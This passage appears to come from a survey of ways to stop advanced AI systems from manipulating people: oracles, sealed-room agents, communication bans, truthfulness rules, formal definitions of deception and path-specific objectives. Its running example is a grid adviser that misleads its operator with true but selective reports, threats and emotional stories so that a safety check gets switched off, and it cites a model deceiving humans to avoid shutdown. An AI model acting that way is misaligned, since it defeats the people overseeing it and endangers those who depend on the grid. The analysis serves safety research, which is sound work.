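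Readers of Ammann's post raised similar doubts. One took her proposal to assume that people are safe from any harmful message shorter than some number of bits, N, and pointed out that nobody knows N. This reader thought N would also have to depend on time, since a thousand harmful bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than the same number spread over a year. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that anyone can prove correct and unique. Neither question has a good answer yet. Scheduling a power grid is a favourable case because engineers can define the cheapest schedule, whereas no one could prove that a quarterly report is the only correct one.

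In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed a "low-bandwidth oracle", which is limited to a small number of bits and must choose its answer from a list that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The reward for each answer must also depend only on that answer, because otherwise the oracle has an incentive to give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

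The same condition applies when people divide a question. Suppose they consider any 5-bit answer safe and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but two answers that are safe separately may not be safe together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider dividing the question safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

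### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the oracle's incentive to influence its reader, without limiting the number of bits in its answers. Suppose the electricity company asks the oracle each evening to predict the next day's peak demand.

1. The oracle produces a forecast, and a random draw decides whether to erase it.
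2. On about 99 nights in 100 there is no erasure. The machine gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and only then does anybody read the forecast.
3. On the remaining night, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the real peak and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.

The whole reward is:

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means the oracle maximises its expected score by giving its actual expectation of F. One example is −(F − o)², the negative of the squared error.

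The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative forecast. On nights when people read the forecast, the reward is zero whatever they do. On other nights, manipulation changes nobody's behaviour and only makes the forecast less accurate. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to state the peak it would expect if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle could talk its way out of confinement, so the argument holds however persuasive the system is, provided it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

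They tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw a forecast, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, as might happen if investors reacted to it. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody saw but not on the published ones, because it was forecasting what each company would make if nobody saw the forecast. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy on published forecasts would have pushed it towards 10.5 for that company, because that forecast makes itself come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

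The company may want a forecast to be wrong in this way. If the oracle forecasts a shortage and people respond by using less electricity, the warning has prevented the shortage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about questions about future risks. It also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so the company wouldn't have to throw away real forecasts.

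In the original design, the oracle learns slowly if it learns only from erasures. With one question a day and one erasure in every hundred questions, collecting 100 examples would take about 27 years. A demand forecaster could avoid much of this delay by learning from old records first, because its own forecasts did not influence them.

The harder restriction is on which questions can be asked, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer when nobody reads it. A forecast of tomorrow's peak demand is easy to score. A prediction of whether a repair would work is harder, because somebody would have to carry out the repair even when the answer had been erased. The question "How much spare capacity should the regulator require?" has no measured outcome to score an answer against. A counterfactual oracle could therefore replace the adviser's forecasts, but it could not replace most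 of its advice.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that can give advice. People read everything it writes, but the agent receives its whole reward before they can act on what they read outside the room.

The agent runs on a computer with no network connection, in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and the agent gets zero reward for the remaining steps. In each episode the agent tries to maximise only that episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside wouldn't increase them.

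This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, but the agent has to learn a world model from experience, and it might come to believe that its reward depends on something outside the room that it could influence. Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. To favour benign models, they penalise memory use. If a model needs ℓ cells of memory to simulate an episode, its initial weight is proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight.

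The main safety theorem concerns what happens as the penalty becomes more severe:

limit as β → 0 of P(from some episode onwards, the agent's model is always benign) = 1

It has two assumptions besides a computer that nobody has tampered with.

- The true description of the world must be among the models that the agent considers. This makes the set of models so enormous that no real computer could run the agent.
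- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The intuition is that simulating a room together with the world outside takes more memory than simulating the room.

Cohen and colleagues have some evidence for the assumption about memory. Among better-than-average programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. Cohen and colleagues describe this result only as a proof of concept. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) present the agent again in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* and still say it is far from practical.

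The guarantee also applies only eventually. With a severe enough penalty, the agent probably reaches a point after which its model is always benign, but the theorem puts no limit on how many episodes that takes. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would probably learn that opening the door stops its rewards well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

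A benign model doesn't make the agent honest. The agent has an incentive to give convincing solutions, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people can safely correct such deception by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can return and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next proposal. That is reasonable if the mistake shows up before it does serious damage, but an operator who leaves the room convinced that the contingency check is useless might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

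A control room also can't be a sealed room, because the operator's decisions affect the city within minutes. The grid company could instead hold a planning session in a sealed room every evening, with the operator rewarding the plan before opening the door. The adviser would then gain nothing from a blackout the next day or from influencing more operators, but it would still gain from a plan that looked better than it was.

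People usually judge an adviser by how well things turn out when someone follows the advice. Neither the counterfactual oracle nor the boxed agent gets a reward on that basis, because that would also give the system a reason to influence what people do. The oracle gets its reward from real outcomes, but only when nobody has used its answer. The boxed agent writes for a reader, but gets its reward before anyone knows how the advice worked out.

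A verifier that sees only a schedule or a message couldn't check these guarantees. They are about what a system built in a certain way has reason to do, so people who rely on them have to know how the system's rewards work and trust that it learned to pursue those rewards.

### Forbidding messages altogether

Dalrymple conceded that boundaries don't protect people well against persuasion, and described a much simpler rule that would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. In his outline of how to enforce it, AI systems of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would examine each proposed action. The gatekeeper would reject any action that these systems could read as a message with "nontrivial semantics", meaning substantive content.

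The rule would block the request to switch off the contingency check, whether the adviser made it honestly, misleadingly or as a threat. It would also block the notes on the bills and the reports to the regulator. Nobody would have to define manipulation, measure how persuasive the adviser is or predict what the operator would do after reading its text. No physical limit considered so far does as much in all three tests.

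It does so by making the grid adviser silent, and the tests ruled out silence as a trivial solution. The cost varies a good deal from one use to another:

| What the company loses | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| Warnings that a transformer is too hot now | A thermometer and an ordinary alarm |
| Warnings that a transformer will probably fail next week | A simpler forecasting program, probably less accurate |
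| Explanations of an unusual schedule | Engineers who work it out themselves, slowly |
| Advice on what to build or how much to keep in reserve | Human planners, or a weaker AI system |

Of what the ban would remove, the explanations may matter most for safety. If the adviser shuts down three power stations on a windless evening, the operator has to decide whether to override it without knowing why it chose that schedule. The ban would also remove the medical agent's entire product, which is its treatment recommendations.

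Dalrymple's rule covers only superhuman AI systems, so one compromise is to let weaker systems communicate with people instead. But the chatbots in the persuasion trials already did better than champion debaters, and people use similar chatbots every day. Whoever enforces the rule would have to decide whether "superhuman" refers to general ability or the ability to persuade.

"Nontrivial semantics" has no formal definition either. Every schedule conveys some meaning, because an operator who sees a power station shut down can infer that something may be wrong with it. The supervising systems would have to judge how much meaning is too much, so they would filter schedules with some error rate rather than prove that each one follows the rule. One commenter doubted that anyone would adopt the rule, because companies and governments already use such systems to compete with each other.

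Dalrymple has also suggested milder rules. Under one, a very capable system could influence people's minds only by achieving the goals they had agreed for it. The grid adviser could make customers happier by keeping the lights on, but not by telling them how well it was doing. He argues that very fast economic growth doesn't require direct public access to general-purpose chatbots, because people could agree on specifications for many narrow systems instead.

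Another approach is to let a system talk to people only through a highly structured script. For the grid, this could be a list of 16 fixed messages to the operator, such as "transformer seven is overheating". *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* describes a way to enforce such a list, in which a fixed program converts whatever a language model produces into one of a small set of permitted outputs before it reaches the outside world. Each of the 16 messages then carries at most four bits, however clever the model is.

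Rare warnings fit into a small budget. A warning that the adviser sends on one day in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits a day. The adviser can't send the request to switch off the check because it isn't on the list. But people made that decision by reading sixteen sentences and leaving one out, and the bit count didn't help them. Somebody also has to decide what happens if the check really is faulty and the most useful message isn't on the list.

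Dalrymple now seems less inclined to limit how much capable systems may say. In *Dialogue*, he says that superpersuasion would be good for AI agents to have, provided that their morality became correspondingly more robust. In comments posted as davidad, he warns that language models can shape their users' beliefs and values, and advises people to insist on honesty and learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions. The advice is sensible for an operator but may be hard to follow, since participants in the contest with expert debaters were poor at noticing falsehoods.

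## Forbidding false statements and deception

A cap on bits restricts warnings and harmful requests alike because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. The simplest rule that does depend on meaning is that the AI system may say only true things. The grid adviser could still warn and explain, and a program could check some of its claims directly. For example, if the adviser writes that transformer seven has reached 95 °C, the program can check the sensor reading.

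### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, worked out in detail how such a rule might apply to AI systems that talk to people. They define three properties:

- A system is *truthful* if everything it states is true.
- It is *honest* if it believes everything it states.
- It is *undeluded* if everything it believes is true.

Evans and colleagues prefer a rule requiring truthfulness to one requiring honesty, partly because people can check whether a statement is true without knowing what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. They also argue that if training rewards a system for being honest and, by accident, for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. An adviser that gained from having the contingency check switched off could come to sincerely believe that the check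 is unreliable. A large system might also lack a single set of beliefs, which Evans and colleagues compare to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other employees know is false.

No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard forbids only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. For example, an adviser that repeats a reading from a failed sensor is negligent if it had access to a maintenance log that recorded the failure, but not if nobody had noticed the failure.

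By design, the standard excludes the effects of a statement. Evans and colleagues think that tracing harm through those effects would be expensive, and that investigators would miss people who never realised they had been deceived. The injury specification is almost the reverse, because it counts effects regardless of what anybody said. Under the standard, somebody still has to rule on what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the body that does this and use it for censorship or propaganda. That could be a problem for rulings on whether rooftop solar panels make blackouts more likely, though hardly for rulings on the temperature of a transformer.

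The rule would still permit most of the adviser's ways of getting the check switched off. "Switch off the contingency check" is a request, so it is neither true nor false. The misleading list of disconnections leaves out that engineers have replaced the faulty sensor, but it contains only real incidents. A countdown is accurate if the adviser will withdraw its offer when the time runs out, and a threat is accurate if the adviser means it.

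Evans and colleagues call their standard *narrow* truthfulness for this reason. A *broadly* truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, and would be clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. They want AI systems to be broadly truthful, but think the idea is too vague to enforce.

They propose a partial remedy for misleading truths, which they call *truthfulness amplification*. The listener asks a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the last message misleading. An adviser that has hidden the sensor replacement can't truthfully answer no, and if it refuses to answer, the refusal is a warning. This could help a lot in the operator test, particularly if the control-room software asked the question automatically, since a tired operator might not think to ask. It doesn't help customers, because an electricity bill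 gives them no way to ask a follow-up question.

### The prosecutor's investigation

Follow-up questions are effective against an adviser that is hiding something. An adviser could also influence a decision without hiding anything, by choosing what anyone, including the adviser, finds out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse this in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

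The judge has to convict or acquit. She wants to reach the right verdict and regards the two mistakes as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts when it is exactly 0.5.) Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

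Imagine 100 such defendants, of whom 30 are guilty.

- With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them, because 0.3 is less than 0.5.
- With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants.
- The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt for each at exactly 0.5 and convicts all 60.

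The prosecutor incriminates as many innocent people as the judge's threshold allows. If the investigation incriminates x of them, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

30 / (30 + x)

This is at least 0.5 when x is at most 30. Since there are 70 innocent defendants, the investigation should incriminate each with probability 30/70, or 3/7.

No other investigation could do better. A rational judge's belief can go up or down, but on average it has to equal the 0.3 she started with. Suppose she convicts with probability c. Her belief is at least 0.5 whenever she convicts and can't be below zero when she acquits, so

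0.5 × c ≤ 0.3

and c is at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit because his investigation completely clears the 40 defendants it doesn't incriminate. He gains nothing from leaving the judge with some doubt about a person she is going to acquit anyway.

With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same number as with no investigation. If there were no investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. The prosecutor's investigation leads her to correctly convict 30 defendants and correctly acquit 40, but she also sends 30 innocent people to prison. A full investigation would have let her get all 100 verdicts right.

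It is hard to call this manipulation, because the prosecutor's influence isn't covert and works through the judge's reasoning instead of bypassing it. A later review, Kamenica (2019), defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and considers only people who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally.

The legal duty to report the result helps the prosecutor. If he could say anything, he would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't misreport does at least as well as under any other arrangement for communicating with a rational listener. A proof that the grid adviser never lies could therefore make it more influential with a careful reader.

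### Choosing which study to run

Suppose the regulator must either approve or reject a proposal to halve the required spare capacity. The regulator and the adviser both think there is a 30% chance that halving it is safe, and the regulator will approve if its estimate reaches 50%. The adviser wants approval because spare capacity is expensive, so it offers to run a simulation. It publishes the design beforehand and the full results afterwards.

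If the adviser simulated every winter on record, the study would show whether halving the reserve is safe, and the regulator would approve 30% of the time. The adviser instead simulates a selection of milder winters. The grid always passes this easier test if halving the reserve is safe, and passes with probability 3/7 if it is unsafe. The regulator therefore approves 60% of the time, and half of those approvals are unsafe.

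Every sentence in the adviser's report is true. The regulator learns nothing new from follow-up questions, because it already knows which winters the adviser left out, and the adviser hasn't simulated them either.

Caution helps the regulator a good deal. If it thinks a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, it will approve only if it is at least 90% confident that approval is right. The adviser's best study then succeeds with probability 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, barely more than the 30% for a full study. Robertson finds that a prosecutor still gains from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. In the grid example, an adviser that expected a threshold of 50% would design a study that never persuaded a regulator with a threshold of 90%.

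The adviser also has to know the regulator's initial belief. If it were 20% instead of 30%, a pass in the same study would raise it only to about 37%, and the regulator would say no. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior belief and looks for investigations that work reasonably well across the possible priors. An adviser that had read years of the regulator's rulings could probably estimate the regulator's initial belief fairly well.

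The result also depends on the decision being yes-or-no. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can choose any policy on a continuous scale. Under the preferences they assume, the lobbyist does best by commissioning a fully revealing study if the two sides' interests are close enough, and no study otherwise. A regulator that could set the reserve at any level might therefore face fewer partly informative studies.

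The most direct protection would be for the regulator to choose the study. Even a small second study would help, because a pass leaves the regulator exactly undecided. Both measures concern who decides what to investigate, which a rule against false statements by the adviser doesn't cover.

### Deception as an intended false belief

A specification could forbid deception instead of falsehood. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception mathematically. A *structural causal game* is a graph of how several agents' decisions affect each other and the world, with the probabilities and payoffs.

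Their main example is a war game between a signaller S and a target T:

X ⇢ D_S ⇢ D_T

X, D_S, D_T → U_S

X, D_T → U_T

X is the signaller's strength, which is "strong" with probability 0.9 and otherwise "weak". D_S is the signaller's decision whether to defend or retreat, and D_T is the target's decision whether to attack. U_S and U_T are their payoffs. A dashed arrow means an agent observes something before deciding, and a solid arrow means one thing affects another.

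The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In one equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

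Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by what agents do in this game and in altered versions of it.

- An agent *believes* a statement φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. To test this, add an arrow that lets the agent observe φ. The target never attacks a signaller that defends, but would attack if it could see that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong.
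- An agent *intends* to influence something if that was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently if the effect had already been achieved. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It defends in order to prevent the attack.

S *deceives* T about φ if all of these hold:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
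3. S does not believe φ.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so defending is not evidence that it believes it is strong.

The requirement of intention excludes accidents. If one submarine honestly sends another the location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender hasn't deceived anyone. The last condition excludes mistakes. A tennis umpire who calls a ball in when it was out intends the players to believe the call, but also believes it.

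This definition covers the misleading list of disconnections. Let φ be "the check is faulty". The adviser sends the list to get the check switched off, and wouldn't send it if the operator were about to switch the check off anyway. The operator acts as though the check is faulty, and would have left it on if they had known it worked. The adviser would have sent the same list whether or not the check was faulty, so it doesn't believe φ.

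The study of mild winters also seems to count as deception whenever halving the reserve turns out to be unsafe. The adviser intends the approval and would have run the same study whether or not halving was safe. The regulator acts as though halving is safe and would have refused had it known otherwise. This verdict may well be right, but it implies that the regulator "believes" halving is safe while giving it no more than a 50% chance. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief may be more precise than an all-or-nothing one. They also warn that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

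An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), tries to avoid beliefs and intentions altogether. It defines an *incentive to deceive* by comparing the actual game with one in which the target can see the truth. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and a human can shut it down. An unaligned system gains 1 point from not helping people but loses far more if it is shut down, so in equilibrium both kinds of system help and the human leaves both running. If the human could see which kind of system it was, they would shut down the unaligned one. The system therefore has an incentive to deceive.

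The 2022 definition is deliberately broad. It covers lies of omission and even cases where an AI system denies people information that the system itself lacks. The adviser does something very close to this by not simulating the hard winters. Ward and colleagues suggest that such a high standard may suit safety-critical applications.

It is probably too high for the grid. Suppose the adviser shares all the operator's goals and forecasts as well as it can which transformers will fail. Some of its forecasts are wrong, and on those days the operator would have acted differently had they seen the truth. The definition compares the operator's actions only with what they would do if they could see the truth, so taken literally it implies that this adviser also has an incentive to deceive.

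### Deception as making the listener worse off

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, start from the listener instead. They point out that nobody can tell the whole truth about anything complicated, so some omission is inevitable, and that a technically false statement can bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth. They measure deception by how much the listener loses from the conversation:

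regret = (expected reward if the listener acts on their prior beliefs) − (expected reward if they act on their beliefs after hearing the speaker)

The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if negative, and neutral if zero. (These signs follow the paper's text, where a speaker is deceptive when the listener's reward falls. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order.) The reward can reflect practical outcomes, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or both.

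Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with people's judgments. They showed 50 people a total of 1,500 short interactions, in which someone sold a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, or two colleagues made small talk. The participants rated the speaker's deceptiveness from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each measure, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

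| Scenario | Regret about outcomes | Regret about beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The researchers used regression to learn how to combine the two kinds of regret, which probably inflates the combined score somewhat. Still, people's idea of deception seems to depend more on what the listener ends up believing than on what the listener loses.

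The regulator's study shows how much depends on averaging. Give the regulator 1 point for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. If halving the reserve is unsafe, the regulator would have correctly refused without the study, and now wrongly approves with probability 3/7, so regret is 3/7. If halving is safe, the regulator would have wrongly refused and now approves, so regret is −1. Averaged over both possibilities,

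0.7 × 3/7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0

and the adviser is exactly neutral. A specification could instead require that regret never be positive in any possible state of the world. That would block the study, but it would also block every honest forecast that is sometimes wrong.

A full study might be a better baseline. The regulator does 0.3 points worse on average with the half-informative study than with a full one. But somebody would then have to decide which study the adviser should have run, and full studies aren't always affordable.

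It also matters whose reward the formula counts. If the operator's reward is a quiet shift, a message that gets a noisy safety system switched off qualifies as altruistic, even if this harms people outside the control room.

### Whether an AI system has beliefs

Some definitions of deception refer to the deceiver's beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have any. Thormann surveys the dispute in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Goldstein and Lederman, and Cappelen and Dever, argue that we should attribute beliefs and desires to language models for the same reason we attribute them to people, namely that this best explains and predicts what they do. Opponents reply that the models' answers are unstable in ways that are hard to reconcile with beliefs. Perhaps a model only repeats patterns in its training text, or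 plays a character, in which case the beliefs would be the character's.

Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the models that differ between true and false sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that such patterns are candidates for beliefs to the extent that they are accurate, consistent with each other, similar across topics, and used by the model to produce its answers. Researchers still dispute how well any known pattern meets these criteria.

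Other philosophers define deception without reference to the deceiver's mind. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have all the available relevant information and enough time to think. An operator with the full maintenance records and time to study them would conclude that the check works, so on this definition the misleading list is deceptive whatever the adviser believes. Leonard Dung's minimal account also requires that the behaviour occur because the false belief serves the system's goals, but he counts anything as a goal if attributing it helps to predict the system.

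Thormann objects that both definitions can count honest mistakes as deception. Suppose a language model has picked up the false claim from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks, the model says it exists and links to a forum as evidence. The user is now further from the truth, and convincing the user may also serve the model's goal of getting good ratings. But the model has only repeated an error that it also believes, as far as it has beliefs at all.

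Thormann's solution is to require something weaker than beliefs and desires, called *g-beliefs* and *g-desires* (the "g" is for "generalized"). A system g-believes p and g-desires q if it has internal states whose function is to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q when p is true. Changing either state alone must also be able to change the behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because whether it heats the room depends on both the temperature it measures and the temperature it is set to, while a table doesn't because it can't respond differently to anything.

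Strategic deception then means causing a listener to have a false belief that the deceiver g-believes is false, because the deceiver g-desires the listener to have that belief and g-believes its behaviour will produce it. A thermostat can't do this because none of its states are about what anybody thinks. An adviser might be doing it if it left out the sensor replacement only when writing to operators who hadn't heard about it. A chatbot that flatters everyone by reflex would not be engaging in strategic deception.

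How much this distinction matters depends on what the definition is for. Tarsney argues that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of what goes on inside it. Thormann agrees, but thinks a strategic deceiver is more dangerous because it can adapt to its listener. Tarsney's point seems stronger for a safety specification, since the city loses power whether the adviser was scheming or mistaken. The distinction matters more when the company decides after the blackout whether to keep the adviser, because better data would correct a mistake, while a strategic deceiver would probably look for another message that worked.

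Evans and colleagues suggest a way to identify lies without relying on the speaker's beliefs. They describe a lie as a falsehood that, across many slightly different situations, would closely follow what benefits the speaker and hardly follow the facts. Developers could test the adviser on 1,000 simulated histories, with a faulty check in half of them. If it recommended switching off the check equally often in both halves, the operator could learn nothing about the check from its recommendation. The test seems useful only if the adviser doesn't recognise the simulation. Thormann warns that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside.

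### What the definitions let through

The table applies four rules to messages the adviser might send. The rule about outcomes assumes that the operator cares about the city's safety.

| Message | No negligent falsehoods (Evans and colleagues) | No intended false beliefs (Ward and colleagues, 2023) | No worse outcomes for the listener (Abdulhai and colleagues) | No beliefs further from informed ones (Tarsney) |
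|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of real disconnections that omits the sensor replacement | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A true account, at four in the morning, of a patient who died after the check cut off a hospital | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| A claim that the check is faulty, based on an error nobody could have noticed | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| True stories about solar faults on electricity bills, chosen because customers read them | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
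| An invented deadline that gets the operator to save an overheating transformer | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |

The story about the patient assumes an operator who knows that the check works but switches it off anyway because they can't bear the thought of another death. The operator has no false belief about the check, so a rule against deception doesn't block the story. Designers could ban appeals to fear, but some messages should frighten people, such as a warning that a transformer is about to explode next to a maintenance crew. The rule about outcomes does block the story, but the verifier needs a model of how the operator will react in order to apply it. A rule about words might have made that model unnecessary.

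The stories on the bills influence customers without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues warn that AI systems may manipulate people even when their designers didn't intend it, and here even the adviser isn't trying to change opinions of solar panels. Its training rewarded notes that customers read, and customers read the ones about fires and faults. It would print the same stories even if nobody's opinion changed, so by Ward and colleagues' test it doesn't intend the change. The rule about outcomes doesn't block the stories, because each customer loses almost nothing by being slightly wrong about solar power. Tarsney's rule blocks them if informed customers would think better of solar panels, but someone has to establish what those customers would think.

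If a specification required a message to pass all four rules, it would block every message in the table, including the invented deadline that saves a transformer, a message many people would gladly give up. But it would allow the study of mild winters if the verifier judged the outcome by its average and counted a 50% belief as undecided. It would also block honest mistakes, which a verifier can't recognise in advance unless it knows more than the adviser.

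### Preventing propaganda without defining it

Dalrymple has proposed doing without a definition. In the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023), a commenter raised the possibility that AI-driven propaganda could make everyone effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could write a specification against this. To check whether an AI system's argument is leading people astray, you would apparently need to know what they truly value, or how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad.

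Dalrymple replied that a guaranteed-safe system would never offer people such arguments. It would argue only that its plan satisfies the specification. People would settle questions of value earlier, while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans.

His design also discourages the plan itself from including propaganda. It penalises a plan for making the world diverge from how things would have gone without powerful AI, and its world model leaves human behaviour largely unspecified. If the model did specify how people would behave, the system might try to control them to keep them on that course. If the model doesn't predict how people respond to words, the system can't work out which words would control them, so its best option is to leave them alone. The commenter asked how anyone would define divergence, since everything an AI system does has some knock-on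 effects on people.

This approach suits a system that outputs only schedules. The grid adviser also writes to people, and with such an open model the verifier would block nearly everything the adviser wrote. A detailed model of how people react to language would let the verifier approve more messages. Dalrymple treats building such a model as a form of misuse, because an AI system could also use it to find the words that influence people most.

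## Forbidding influence on what people want

The true story about the patient who died persuades the operator to switch off the contingency check without giving them a false belief. It changes how much one kind of risk matters to them, which a rule about statements can't prevent. Some researchers therefore study the effect on the person instead of the words. Much of this work began with recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles people see, because such a system can get more clicks by changing its users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

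### Leaving nothing to gain from a changed mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to damage on purpose. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want to specify which opinions of solar power an electricity company should reward. The paper proposes leaving this unspecified and training the AI system so that it gets no reward for changing the delicate part.

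They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram. For the grid adviser it has two main routes from action to reward:

A → S → R

A → Z → R

A is the adviser's action, such as a message. Z is the delicate state, here the operator's opinion of the check. S is everything else that matters, such as the state of the power lines, and R is the reward. S and Z also affect each other over time. The path through Z gives the adviser its incentive to change the operator's opinion. The remedy is to cut the arrows into Z from A and S during training, and to calculate the reward as if the operator's opinion had developed without the action:

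objective(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

U is the total reward, a is the action the system is considering, and ā is a default action, such as sending nothing. Z_ā is the opinion the operator would have had after the default action.

Suppose the check blocks cheap schedules, which costs £10,000 a day, and the adviser is rewarded for the money it saves. One message would give a 5% chance that the operator switches the check off. Under ordinary training, that message is worth £500 a day in expected reward. Under a path-specific objective it is worth nothing, because the reward is calculated as if the operator never changes their mind. This would be true even if the chance were 50%, so nobody has to measure how persuasive the adviser is.

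Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent whose reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path takes the long path instead. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, so it still adapts to changes that it had no reason to cause. The adviser would likewise adjust its schedules if an engineer persuaded the operator to switch off the check.

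The method can also remove the adviser's reason to send useful messages. A warning about a hot transformer works by changing what the operator thinks, so if all the operator's beliefs are delicate, the adviser gains nothing from sending it. The designers would have to let the adviser benefit from beliefs about temperatures but not from beliefs about the check. Farquhar and colleagues admit that choosing what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and that psychological states are hard to observe. Designers generally can't identify these path-specific effects through experiments over more than one time step, so they have to estimate them in a simulation.

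A system with no incentive to change opinions may still change them. Suppose the adviser earns reward when customers read the notes on their bills. For two months it must send either stories about solar faults or tips for saving energy. In the first month, 12% of customers would read the fault stories. The stories would make customers more worried, so 20% would read them in the second month. The tips would be read by 13% in either month.

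- Ordinary training compares 12 + 20 = 32 with 13 + 13 = 26, and favours the fault stories.
- A path-specific objective holds people's worries constant. It compares 12 + 12 = 24 with 26, and favours the tips.

If only 10% of customers read the tips, however, the fault stories score 24 on the path-specific objective and the tips score 20. The adviser therefore sends the fault stories, and customers become more worried as a side effect.

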